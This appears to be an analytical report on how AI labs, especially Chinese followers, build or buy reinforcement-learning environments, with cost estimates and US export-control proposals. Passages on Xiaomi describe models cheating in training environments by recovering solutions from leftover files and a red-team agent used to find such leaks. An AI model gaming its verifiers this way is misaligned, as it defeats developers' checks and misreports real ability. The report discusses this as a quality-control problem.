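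Xiaomi also reports that training on about 120,000 coding environments improved its model's results on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's result for a model trained on search and code. Xiaomi may have used more coding tasks, or its model may have started with different weaknesses. Both companies show the transfer mainly in graphs, so their results are hard to compare.

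By October, Xiaomi had given agents more of the work. For the office environments in *MiMo-V2.6*, a planning agent designs a workplace and decides what its files and databases should contain. Several agents produce the contents in parallel. A reviewing agent then checks that names, totals and dates agree across files, and the pipeline repairs any contradictions. Another agent explores the finished workplace and writes tasks for it, starting from a list of common professional tasks. The process produced thousands of environments.

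Xiaomi creates some of its coding tasks by finding a function in an existing program, describing what it does and asking the model to build it. This needs no bug report or pull request, so Xiaomi can use far more code than if it relied on past bug fixes alone. But people still supply much of the raw material. Xiaomi's employees contributed requests from their daily work, and the company added public datasets and tasks from licensed vendors. Its security tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a collection of tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities that people have confirmed. The model has to write an input that crashes the program, and a simple program then checks whether the type and location of the crash match the original report.

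Agents do much of the checking too. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then examines the attempts, the tests and the known fix, works out what a correct solution requires, and judges each attempt. If it disagrees with the test results on any attempt, the task goes to further review. Another agent tries to cheat in each coding environment, for example by recovering the solution from leftover files. Xiaomi fixed the leaks this agent found and reran it until it could not cheat in any of the environments.

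The leaks that CMLKevin and Sun report in Xiaomi's released environments suggest that such checks may miss common faults, even though Xiaomi confirmed cheating in fewer than 2% of attempts during training. An agent may stop finding leaks only because it can't think of anything else to try.

Training on the whole mixture raised Xiaomi's larger model from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, and its smaller one from 48.7 to 65.7. Xiaomi doesn't say how much of the improvement came from tasks agents generated.

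### Do synthetic environments help on unfamiliar tasks?

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on whether AI models can build environments themselves. The team at Apple had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 64 applications from scratch, including shops, music players and banking tools. For each application, the model listed the features, designed a database and wrote the functions an agent can call, typically about 144. It then wrote 458,752 tasks, each with a starting database, a verifier and a solution. The pipeline kept a task only if the verifier rejected the starting database and accepted the database after the solution ran.

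The Apple researchers used imitation, because running reinforcement learning for all 849 of the models they trained would have cost too much. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, attempted each task up to four times, and smaller Qwen models learned from its successes. The researchers then tested them on benchmarks with different tools and tasks:

| Model size | AppWorld, before and after | BFCL, before and after | ASTRA-Bench, before and after |
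|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.7 → 66.4 | 27.3 → 51.1 | 57.4 → 74.2 |
| 9 billion | 26.4 → 77.0 | 39.3 → 53.6 | 71.8 → 76.8 |
| 27 billion | 61.5 → 81.5 | 54.4 → 65.0 | 80.2 → 82.3 |

These are large gains on unfamiliar tasks. Some of AppWorld's tasks require several applications, although each training task used only one. But the gains are smaller for the stronger models, partly because they had less left to gain. On AppWorld, the training also removed a smaller share of the 27-billion-parameter model's failures (52%) than of the 9-billion-parameter model's (69%). A frontier model would probably gain less still. The models were also learning from a stronger teacher, so some of the improvement is distillation.

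Generated data can also make a model worse. Szot and colleagues trained the two smaller models on a large public dataset from NVIDIA, in which a language model had made up the tools' responses without running any real program. In five of eight comparisons, the trained model scored below the original. The researchers blame the data's short and simple tasks. Apple's pipeline avoids made-up responses by running real code that changes a real database, which keeps a long series of actions consistent.

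More environments don't guarantee a better result either. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers 1,000 generated environments and reports that agents trained in them do better in unfamiliar ones. In Apple's comparison on BFCL, however, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by only one point, from 41.3 to 42.3. EnvScaler, with 191 environments, raised the same model's score to 51.9, *EnvFactory* raised it to 49.0, and Apple's own data raised it to 55.6. The methods differed in training and in the amount of data, so the scores don't show which environments are better.

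Apple's environments also have no simulated user to ask for changes or answer questions, and they lack long email threads and realistic documents. Szot and colleagues acknowledge that text a model invents from scratch lacks this depth. Xiaomi tries to fix this by starting from real files, which someone must first collect.

Automatic methods can also keep tasks at the right difficulty as a model improves. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) starts with existing command-line tasks and makes each one harder, easier or more varied, depending on the current model. It rewrites the instruction, files, solution and tests together, because changing only the instruction could leave tests that check the wrong thing. It accepts only new tasks that pass verification.

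### Will automation replace hand-made tasks?

Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize expected labs to move away from generated tasks by about August 2026 because the tasks would be too similar and teach too little. Xiaomi instead gave agents more of the work during 2026. DeepSeek's results also suggest that generated tasks don't have to be too easy. But the tasks are still narrow. DeepSeek's general tasks all had answers that a program could check, and Apple's all took place in applications without realistic documents.

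Mechanize's forecast was mainly about the leading labs, which use far more compute per task and publish little about their data. Mercor's revenue from expert work kept growing fast in 2026, so demand for human experts has not collapsed. Labs seem to be using more human work and more environments built by AI models.

Ryan Greenblatt expects automation to help gradually, with no threshold at which it suddenly takes over, and this view fits the published record best. In 2025, Badertdinov and colleagues found a working installation for at least one task in 31% of repositories. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives a 70% success rate for Xiaomi's automatic setup across eight programming languages, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. A person still checked every SWE-smith installation in 2025, whereas Xiaomi's agents now also look for bad tests and leaks. A sudden change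 could still come later, for example if models became able to judge reliably whether a task is sound.

The researcher Shital Shah argues that people alone can no longer scale environments. The size of recent pools supports this, and none of the large ones described here was built by people alone. But people wrote the original bug fixes, confirmed the vulnerabilities and produced the office files. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, says automatic methods have extended environments beyond what people design by hand, but concludes that building individual environments isn't enough to provide large-scale, diverse and reliable training.

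Models seem to be taking over the job of assembling and testing tasks much faster than they are replacing the human work those tasks draw on. A lab can cheaply generate a thousand more simulated shops, but it may learn little from them about how an insurance office works.

### How much compute does it take to make a task?

If models write and test the tasks, a lab can get more tasks by running more models. Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's procedures allow a rough estimate of the cost. The estimate assumes that writing a candidate task takes one agent session as long as an average Xiaomi rollout, about 130,000 tokens, and that auditing it takes another. It also assumes that half the candidates fail, as in SWE-smith, and that tokens cost $5 per million, a third of the price Mechanize assumed. The main difference between the two procedures is then how many times a model attempts each candidate, so the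 table compares the four attempts in Xiaomi's audit with the 100 in DeepSeek's filter.

| | Four attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per candidate (writing, attempts, audit) | 6 | 102 |
| Sessions per accepted task | 12 | 204 |
| Tokens per accepted task | 1.6 million | 27 million |
| Cost per accepted task | $8 | $133 |

Both figures could easily be several times too high or too low. Planting a bug in a few lines of code takes far fewer tokens than writing an office task, while building a new application takes many more. But Apple's applications supported about 7,000 tasks each, so building one adds few tokens per task. A lab can also stop testing a task as soon as a model solves it. A task with a 12% pass rate takes about eight attempts on average to solve, and only tasks that are never solved use up all 100.

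We can also compare the cost of making a task with the cost of training on it. In *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi reports that rollouts made up 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model, and grading and weight updates made up the rest. One training pass with 16 rollouts therefore costs about as much as 37 rollouts alone. Making a task with four test attempts costs about a third as much as one training pass, and with 100 attempts it costs as much as five to six passes. A lab that uses each task only once or twice could spend more compute on strict testing than on training.

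At these costs, a whole pool of tasks is expensive for a follower. A million tasks at $8 each would cost $8 million, about three times the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its larger model. With 100 attempts at every candidate, the pool would cost $133 million. Buying a million tasks at the prices Barber and Denain reported would cost even more, $200 million to $2 billion.

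Compute can also make old tasks useful again. For some coding tasks that its model passes nearly every time, Xiaomi has an agent compare several attempts and write criteria for good code and good working habits. The reward then becomes

reward = test result × quality of the code × quality of the working process

A failed attempt still scores zero, but passing attempts now get different scores, so the model can learn from them again. Xiaomi spent 12.7% of the larger model's reinforcement-learning budget on grading of all kinds.

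Human checking is harder to replace with compute. Half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $50, six times as much as making a task and running four test attempts on it. If a lab still has an engineer read every task, running more models will save little money.

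## Where do follower labs get their environments?

Follower labs seem to build most of their environments themselves, using AI models for much of the assembly. They also use public collections and buy from outside suppliers, including the American companies that supply the leading labs. Chinese labs reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. If that is right, followers can buy many of the same products as leaders, though in smaller amounts.

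### Buying from American suppliers

The $500 million figure comes from Forbes, which published it in August 2026. According to EconoTimes, two entrepreneurs told Forbes they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers the six largest Chinese labs, so an executive at one of them presumably had to guess what the other five spend. A Lawfare article that calls for restricting such sales puts the total at over $500 million, but it relies on press reports and adds no new evidence.

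The figure also covers data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. Divided evenly, it comes to about $83 million per lab. Anthropic was considering spending twelve times that on environments alone. So even if the Chinese labs spent all of it on environments, their purchases might trail Anthropic's by about as much as their compute does.

Mercor earns little of what the six labs spend. About 2% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came from China, according to a Forbes figure repeated in 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, so its second-quarter revenue from China was at most about $12 million. If the six labs together spend $500 million a year, or about $125 million a quarter, at least nine-tenths of that went to other companies.

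Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers, including Chinese model developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Appen, an Australian company, also serves Chinese developers, as Palazzolo reported in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*.

In November 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an investigation linking nine companies to work for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery. The evidence varied by company, and ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine had sold environments. The clearest case is Mercor, which sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, according to data ChinaTalk reviewed. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting a deal between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the product.

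A follower may be able to buy some of the same tasks as a leader. A vice-president of Mercor told Huang and Wang that the company designs some datasets with a single lab for its exclusive use, and delivers others to several customers if contracts allow. Forbes also described standard datasets that suppliers can offer to many buyers, and reported that ready-made data may save Chinese labs time they would otherwise spend testing training approaches.

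Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of two Mercor competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised the company for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denies that the company helps anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute.

### How much did bought environments help?

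Kourabi and Patel make the strongest claim about the effect of these purchases. In January 2026 they wrote that they thought Surge was selling to Moonshot and Zhipu AI. They believe access to Surge's environments played a huge part in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6. They reason partly that when a company advertises better work in PowerPoint or Excel, the improvement comes directly from more reinforcement learning on such tasks.

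That reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show where the tasks came from. Moonshot and Zhipu AI could have built their own, and Kourabi and Patel don't compare a model trained with Surge's environments to one trained without them. A data supplier also told Huang and Wang in late 2026 that Moonshot rarely buys outside data. Moonshot may have bought more in 2025, when it was developing K2 Thinking, or the supplier may have known only about the Chinese market.

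A guide that Mercor published in September 2026 provides better evidence that bought tasks can help an open-weight model. Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the share that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual $200 to $2,000 per task, the training set would cost about $400,000 to $4 million, which any serious lab could afford. But Mercor sells such tasks and chose which result to publish, and we can't tell from one benchmark how much the model improved at other work.

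### Building in-house

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models at the institute Ai2, visited most of the leading Chinese labs and described the trip in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects, May 2026). He had heard that Anthropic and OpenAI were paying over $10 million for single environments, far more than the prices suppliers have described elsewhere. He wanted to know whether Chinese labs bought the same products or had a domestic industry to supply them.

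The labs told Lambert that the data industry's work was of relatively poor quality and that they were often better off building environments or data themselves. Researchers spent a good deal of their own time on this, and larger companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba could support them with in-house labelling teams. Lambert sees this as part of a wider preference for owning technology. For example, Meituan, a delivery company, trains its own general-purpose language model, while a similar American company would pay for someone else's.

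Kevin Xu formed much the same impression on a group trip to China. Xu writes in the newsletter Interconnect that China has no full-fledged data industry to supply its labs and no equivalent of Scale, Surge or Mercor. Lambert also travelled with a group, and if it was the same trip, the two accounts aren't independent.

DeepSeek seems to put an unusual amount of its researchers' time into data work. An insider quoted by Huang and Wang said that nine in ten of its researchers do work related to data and only a small number study algorithms. At Chinese labs generally, a team waiting for processors may spend the time labelling data. A shortage of compute can therefore free some skilled researchers to make tasks, but they aren't experts in accounting or medicine and can't easily write good tasks in those fields.

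Lambert thinks Chinese researchers are more willing than American ones to do unglamorous work that improves the model. That may be less true at the largest companies. In *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article about the Chinese data trade from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), an industry insider credits ByteDance's video models to senior people who worked on the data themselves. The insider says ByteDance could not repeat this with its language models because nobody wanted to lead the work. Language-model researchers at many big internet companies win promotions for papers and new architectures, and find it hard to get credit for cleaning data.

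### Can labs be both building and buying?

Chinese labs told Lambert they mostly build their own environments, but a Forbes estimate puts Chinese labs' spending with American data firms at $500 million a year. The accounts seem to conflict partly because they concern different labs. Lambert names Moonshot, Zhipu AI, Meituan, Xiaomi, Alibaba's Qwen team, Ant Group's Ling team and 01.ai among the hosts. The Forbes estimate came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, which aren't on that list.

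Buying habits differ a lot between these companies. Huang and Wang report that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more from outside in 2026. DeepSeek has a job dedicated to buying data, while MiniMax only recently began setting up a purchasing process.

Lambert's visits also came before the rush of investment into Chinese data companies in the second half of the year. He asked about environments, while the Forbes figure covers data labelling of all kinds. A lab could build its own coding environments and still pay an American firm for medical questions with expert answers.

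This explanation is harder to apply to Alibaba, because Lambert visited its Qwen team and ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba bought environments from Mercor. Different teams may have had different habits, or researchers may not have wanted to discuss such purchases with an American visitor. A reader who works at one of the labs replied to Lambert that rivalry between Chinese labs is real and that people may have hidden it from a guest. They could also have been discreet about their suppliers.

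Most likely, the largest Chinese companies both build and buy environments, while most of the start-ups build nearly all of their own. How much the large companies spend is less clear. Huxiu (虎嗅网) puts the budget for high-end data in all of China at 1 billion to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $290 million. That is well below the $500 million that Forbes estimates six labs spend with American firms alone. Huxiu's figure may leave out ordinary labelling, or the Forbes estimate may be too high.

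### The boom in Chinese data companies

According to Kourabi and Patel, Chinese investors were already trying to create cheaper domestic competitors to the American suppliers in January 2026. By the autumn, these companies were among the most popular investments in Chinese AI. UniPat, which was less than a year old, was reportedly negotiating in September to raise about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with Alibaba leading the round and Tencent taking part. Its founder had worked on training models and preparing training material for Qwen.

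Osawa reports in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* that one Chinese supplier reached that valuation with only $30 million in orders. Its investors are evidently betting on much larger budgets in 2027.

The better suppliers sell the same combination of task, environment and verifier as American ones. One of UniPat's benchmarks has 3,213 cases from medicine, finance and law, averaging about 22 grading criteria each, and another tests models on 106 jobs in 23 business applications. Copula Lab, founded by former MiniMax staff, is developing long financial tasks in Chinese. Humanlaya looks for the internal records of bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. It can use their emails and work tickets to reconstruct how the firms operated. Kourabi and Patel believe companies in the United States similarly buy defunct start-ups just to get private code for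 making environments.

Huang and Wang found that a record of real user behaviour can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($140 to $430), and a complete record of someone doing a complex piece of work for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). These prices overlap with the $200 to $2,000 that American suppliers charge per task, but the products differ because a record of someone's work usually lacks a working environment and a verifier.

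One training team told Huang and Wang that 10,000 to 100,000 good records are enough to make a model quite good in a specialised field. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, 10,000 records cost about $1.4 million to $4.3 million, so a follower with a modest budget can afford a few professional fields. Labs can also train a separate specialist on each kind of data and then combine the specialists' abilities in one model, which avoids retraining the main model for every field. DeepSeek, for example, distils several specialist models into a single student model.

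Suppliers have trouble selling a customer more of the same kind of record. A lab that buys 100,000 records may turn them into 300,000 by changing their form, so the supplier has to find another branch of law or medicine for the next order. But He and colleagues found variations like these the least useful in training, so the lab may gain much less from them than it would from 300,000 distinct records.

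### Why buyers complain about quality

虎嗅网 blames the weakness of the Chinese industry on distillation. For two years, many Chinese labs trained on answers and reasoning generated by stronger models, which was cheap and quickly brought them to 80% or 90% of the frontier's performance. They therefore had little reason to pay for networks of experts, simulated workplaces or careful rubrics. When foreign labs tightened access to their models and distillation stopped narrowing the gap, the Chinese labs wanted such data but found few suppliers able to make it.

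Much of the work went to an outsourcing industry that had developed by labelling images for self-driving cars. One Beijing lab ordered 100,000 question-and-answer items in law, medicine and programming for 5 million yuan. The table shows how the money passed from the lab to the people who wrote the items.

| Who does the work | Price per item |
|---|---|
| The lab pays the main contractor | 50 yuan |
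| The main contractor pays a regional firm | 30 yuan |
| The regional firm pays campus agents | 12 to 15 yuan |
| The agents pay students | 1.5 to 3 yuan |

The students therefore received 3% to 6% of what the lab paid, for questions that need professional knowledge. Large buyers typically check only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so contractors prepare the first 5% carefully and fill in the rest with scripts. This works only if buyers check from the top of the file, because a random sample would expose it.

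This order was for written answers, and a bad environment can be harder to spot than a bad answer. Buyers often judge data by reading some of it or by training a very small model on it, and one lab may find a batch useful that another finds worthless. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences between the labs' models, because a task that suits one model may be too easy or too hard for another.

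Jinyan Su, a researcher who works on post-training, says that a few leading data companies hire experts, but most small data start-ups sell synthetic data that a person has at most glanced at. Some use free accounts on model platforms to generate records of browser use at almost no cost. A lab could generate such records itself, and if it also built the environment, it could reuse that environment for reinforcement learning.

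Some suppliers create demand by publishing benchmarks that nearly every model fails. To make them hard, they may write verifiers that reject reasonable solutions, leave the instructions ambiguous, or join unrelated jobs into one very long task. They then sell training data from the same source, and training on it raises a lab's score on that benchmark. A lab that buys this data can appear to have narrowed the capability gap without improving much at anything else.

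The larger buyers have begun to respond by training models with and without each supplier's data and measuring the difference. Suppliers whose data doesn't help may lose the customer permanently. These tests use compute, so a lab with few processors has another reason to avoid using many unproven suppliers.

Weak suppliers still get paid because labs have already budgeted the money. A buyer with long experience of the leading Chinese labs told 虎嗅网 that rich companies approved very large budgets for compute and data at the start of the year. The best processors are hard to buy, but data is easy to buy, and buying more of it seems unlikely to do harm. Some of the spending on data may therefore be due more to chip restrictions than to confidence in the data.

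### Using public collections

A lab can also get environments for free. Prime Intellect, an American company, publishes its environments and runs the Environments Hub, meant to be a single place to find them. Kourabi and Patel say most other environment companies keep their code private and supply it to labs under exclusive contracts.

Researchers have published much larger sets of tasks. SWE-rebench and SWE-smith together contain about 71,000 coding tasks, which would cost about $14 million at $200 each. Xiaomi used public datasets in its training and released some of its environments, so followers also benefit from one another's work.

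However, the price of these public collections is a poor measure of their value. Leading labs can download them too, and models may have seen the solutions during pretraining. Nobody has to maintain a public task after its release, so a lab may need to fix faults, such as the leaks reported in Xiaomi's environments, before using it. Public collections also contain much more code and mathematics than professional work.

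### How followers outside China get theirs

Western followers can buy from the leaders' suppliers without the political difficulties that Chinese labs face. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor has told investors its customers include Reflection and Thinking Machines as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A company with plenty of money can also buy the supplier. In 2025, Meta invested in Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, and took some of its experienced staff into Meta's own AI group. Several other labs then mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they valued most, but they could still buy from Surge and Mercor. Elon Musk's xAI has instead hired its own "AI tutors" since it started.

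Customers are another source for Cursor, which makes a programming tool. When programmers ask a coding model for a change and then accept, edit or reject the result, they supply a realistic task and some evidence of the result's quality. *Feeding the machine* reports that Cursor sees its users as producing the sort of data that labs pay for. Kourabi and Patel say such data lets Cursor and Windsurf, a similar company, train their own competitive models without a large lab's resources.

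User data reflects real demand, so a company doesn't have to guess which tasks matter. The Qwen team's gains from user feedback suggest that the signal can be strong. But users' reactions are noisy, and a record of one session can't by itself show what would have happened if the model had done something else. To run many attempts at the same task, the company has to reconstruct the code and tools as they were when the session took place. That is fairly easy with a code repository and much harder with a customer's live accounts.

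The method also works only for companies whose products people already use. Huang and Wang report that a founder with a profitable AI application and extensive records of user behaviour asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice. The friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data, which was tempting at the prices DeepSeek and others were offering. A lab without users can therefore buy some of the kind of data Cursor gets from its customers, but has to keep paying for it.

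Google has an even larger advantage of this kind. It owns Sheets, Docs and Maps, so it doesn't have to build imitations of them, and it can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Kourabi and Patel thought in early 2026 that internal politics had kept Google from making full use of this advantage. They also said Google had tightened limits on automated data collection from products such as Gmail, which makes it harder for other companies to build accurate copies.

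### Fine-tuning on recorded attempts

Huang and Wang report that many Chinese suppliers still deliver recordings in which a person has completed a task and marked each step in advance. These recordings are of little use for reinforcement learning because they don't include what would happen if a model tried a different step. But a lab can use them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked examples and doesn't require a working environment.

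Fine-tuning appeals to a lab with little compute because it needs no rollouts. The lab trains on one good attempt made by a person or a stronger model. It can also keep training on a recorded attempt after the environment that produced it has stopped working.

虎嗅网 reports that every lab trying to catch up wants long reasoning traces for the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. Many data companies generate these using large numbers of accounts on the best foreign models, or using strong open-weight models. They clean up the output, check a sample and sell it as advanced reasoning data. Some took in tens of millions of yuan in revenue within a few months, and some took in over 100 million.

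Labs often use such records to prepare for reinforcement learning, so strong demand for them doesn't mean that followers avoid it. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel thought most Chinese labs were still early in scaling reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek had already trained on about 85,000 tasks by then, and Xiaomi built larger pools of tasks during the year. Fine-tuning seems to appeal most to labs that are further behind, which can still learn a lot by imitating stronger models.

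People in the industry expect the trade in reasoning records to shrink. Foreign labs are making it harder to collect their models' output in bulk, and Chinese labs can generate records from open-weight models without paying an intermediary. Labs can't as easily replace a supplier that has real experts or a working simulation of an insurance office.

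## Could governments restrict the sale of environments as they restrict chips?

The US government could probably stop its largest suppliers from selling environments to Chinese labs, because a few American companies dominate the market and the biggest earns very little in China. But a ban would hardly limit the labs' access to coding environments, which they can build from public code. It would mostly deny them tasks that depend on American professionals, private business records or long experience in building environments. As of early December 2026, the US has no such ban.

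### What American law covers now

Chip controls apply to hardware, and in 2026 Congress worked mainly on closing gaps in them. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which deals with Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy. In August two senators introduced four more bills on export controls and espionage. One would require a yearly assessment of China's chips, data centres, models and humanoid robots, but IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) doesn't list training data among the subjects.

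The closest existing rule on data is the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which limits sales of Americans' personal data to China and other "countries of concern". Its legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. President Biden invoked the act in February 2024, and the Justice Department had written the detailed rule by April 2025. A broker who sells Americans' genomic or location data in bulk to a Chinese company now faces civil or criminal penalties.

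However, section 202.249 of the rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets. A simulated accounting department with invented staff contains no real person's data, so a supplier can sell it to a Chinese lab without breaking this rule. Selling an environment made from real medical or financial records might break it if the supplier left people's details in.

Selling environments to some labs may already require a licence for another reason. Zhipu AI is on the Commerce Department's Entity List (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), and exporting American goods, software or technology to a company on that list generally requires a licence. An environment is partly software, so a supplier might need a licence to sell one to Zhipu. The requirement covers only listed companies, and it is less clear how it applies to a set of written questions.

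### Dagher's proposal

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, Lawfare, September 2026) contains the most detailed plan for a ban. Dagher, who studies law at Yale, wants the president to declare the supply of AI development services to countries of concern a national emergency. The Justice Department would then extend its Data Security Program to several kinds of training data, including experts' worked reasoning and reinforcement-learning environments.

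The department would also list Chinese AI developers and bar American suppliers from selling any of these to them. For any other customer, the supplier would have to find out who really owns the company and what it plans to train. A supplier that ignored obvious warning signs would be liable.

Dagher argues that a ban would make Chinese labs use scarce compute, as well as labour, to build environments themselves. Suppliers use frontier models to generate data and judge attempts, and Mercor's chief executive says the company spends more on tokens than on employees. A Chinese lab that buys a finished task therefore avoids using its own processors to make and test it.

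Environments and datasets that anyone can obtain would stay exempt, partly for legal reasons. The First Amendment protects publishing, and the Berman Amendment to IEEPA prevents the president from directly regulating "informational materials". Dagher therefore aims the rule at data that a supplier makes to a customer's specification, which the government could treat as a service.

Ready-made collections of environments are harder to classify. They aren't public, but suppliers don't build them to a customer's specifications either, and can sell the same one to several labs. If the rule covered these collections, a supplier could argue in court that they are informational materials, but exempting them would let Chinese labs keep buying them.

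### Pressure from Congress

Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, would use government contracts instead. He demanded that suppliers stop working for China if they want such contracts, according to the New York Post article *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, August 2026). The article names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as companies that reportedly did business with Chinese labs, and describes them as Pentagon suppliers too. None of the four responded to the newspaper.

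McCaul objects in particular to helping companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added 65 entities to that list in July and removed ten. It warns that dealing with listed companies already creates risks for government contractors and their vendors. McCaul's condition wouldn't need an emergency order, but it would affect only suppliers that want government work. If it covered only sales to listed companies, suppliers could still sell to every other Chinese lab.

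The CASE report warned that US sales of AI data to China endanger national security and American leadership in technology (Christensen, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China*, October 2026). On 20 November, two House committees found that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

That was only part of one of the committees' five findings. The committees mainly investigated American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). Their recommendations fall under five headings, including punishing illicit extraction from American models and setting durable rules with allies. None of the headings mentions sales of training data.

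### Why a ban might be enforceable

Dagher cites one industry count in which four American companies have more than 75% of the market. They also have few large customers. Mercor gets about 90% of its revenue from developers of AI models, so officials would have to watch only a small number of big contracts.

The largest suppliers would also have little reason to violate a ban. Куликова reports that Mercor's chief executive confirms the company has Chinese customers but says they bring in less than 1% of its revenue. By violating a ban, Mercor would risk criminal penalties, and perhaps its American customers, for very little money.

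Contractors could help with enforcement by reporting violations. Under existing law, people who report IEEPA violations receive 10% to 30% of the penalty, from a $300 million fund. The large suppliers each employ tens of thousands of contractors, but a contractor who writes accounting tasks may not know which lab will receive them.

Enforcement may get harder as the market grows. According to 茄子, Mercor expects to earn more from start-ups and large corporations than from model developers by 2028, and less than a third of its revenue from model developers by 2030. Mercor would then have many more customers to check.

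Smaller suppliers are already a problem for such restrictions. Mercor and Surge together earn about $3 billion a year. If both are among the four companies with three-quarters of the market, the four earn more than $3 billion and the remaining suppliers earn more than $1 billion. That is over twice what the six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend with American data firms, so small suppliers could in principle replace the large ones. Some small suppliers may also depend on Chinese customers much more than Mercor does.

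### How environments could still reach Chinese labs

An environment is a set of files, so one leaked copy could supply every lab in China, whereas a smuggled chip can serve only one data centre at a time. Suppliers can also lose data in a breach, without any sale. Huang and Wang report that the breach that led Meta to stop working with Mercor exposed about 4 terabytes.

A leaked copy loses value faster than a smuggled chip, though. Once a model has mastered the tasks, the lab using the copy needs new ones, and it can't ask the supplier to repair a faulty verifier or write tasks for whatever the model still gets wrong. If a lab stocked up before a ban, its tasks would lose value in the same way, while its chips would keep working for years.

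Sales through subsidiaries have already weakened chip controls. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China need a licence. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, concludes that American firms may have been making such sales for over a year. Dagher's ownership checks should prevent some of this, but a subsidiary can also conceal its purchases by using an independent reseller.

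An American rule would not automatically bind foreign suppliers such as Australia's Appen. ByteDance already looks for data worldwide. Over the past year and a half, it has switched from relying on its own data to buying large amounts from outside at high prices, according to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026).

Labs can also recruit experts without a supplier. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert platforms pay Chinese professionals 100 to 500 yuan ($14 to $70) for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). A lab could recruit professionals in other countries the same way. A ban on services might cover Americans who accepted the work, but thousands of individuals would be harder to monitor than four companies.

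A ban could also encourage distillation. Dagher cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security that Chinese labs collect the outputs of American models partly because China's data industry is immature. Z Finance reports that ByteDance buys so much data partly because it has chosen not to distil. If it lost its American suppliers, it might start distilling, which would undermine American efforts to stop the practice.

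Dagher accepts that some data will always reach China but argues that raising the cost is still worthwhile. This is reasonable if China's replacements are expensive or poor, so the case for a ban depends on how quickly China can produce good ones.

### China's reply and its own measures

*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, answered McCaul within two days with *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026). The article argues that companies in both countries cooperate because of cost and quality, that political pressure will make investors trust American companies less, and that restrictions have only strengthened China's resolve to become self-reliant.

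The newspaper describes American companies as strong in expert-level data work, and Chinese companies as strong in cheap basic labelling and local languages. If that is right, China would have the most trouble replacing expert-level work, which is what a ban would target.

The Chinese government is trying to improve the domestic supply. In June 2026 its National Data Administration published a plan for high-quality datasets in more than two dozen fields (Forward Future, 2026). The programme runs to 2028. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that it partly addresses a shortage of Chinese text, which makes up 1.3% of the web.

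Datasets alone don't give a model an environment to practise in. According to Novaknown, the administration's call on 3 June for professionals to do more data annotation covers reinforcement learning as well as worked examples, which makes it more relevant to environments. These professionals could write tasks and rubrics for a lab that builds the software itself.

Government plans may not fix the industry's main weaknesses. A co-founder of Zhipu complained in People's Daily that China's high-quality data is fragmented. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese labs need to let researchers control data budgets, and suppliers need to invest much more in production. It cites Handshake AI, an American supplier that employs about 800 experts full-time. In September, Tencent moved toward giving researchers control by putting its data department under its chief AI scientist.

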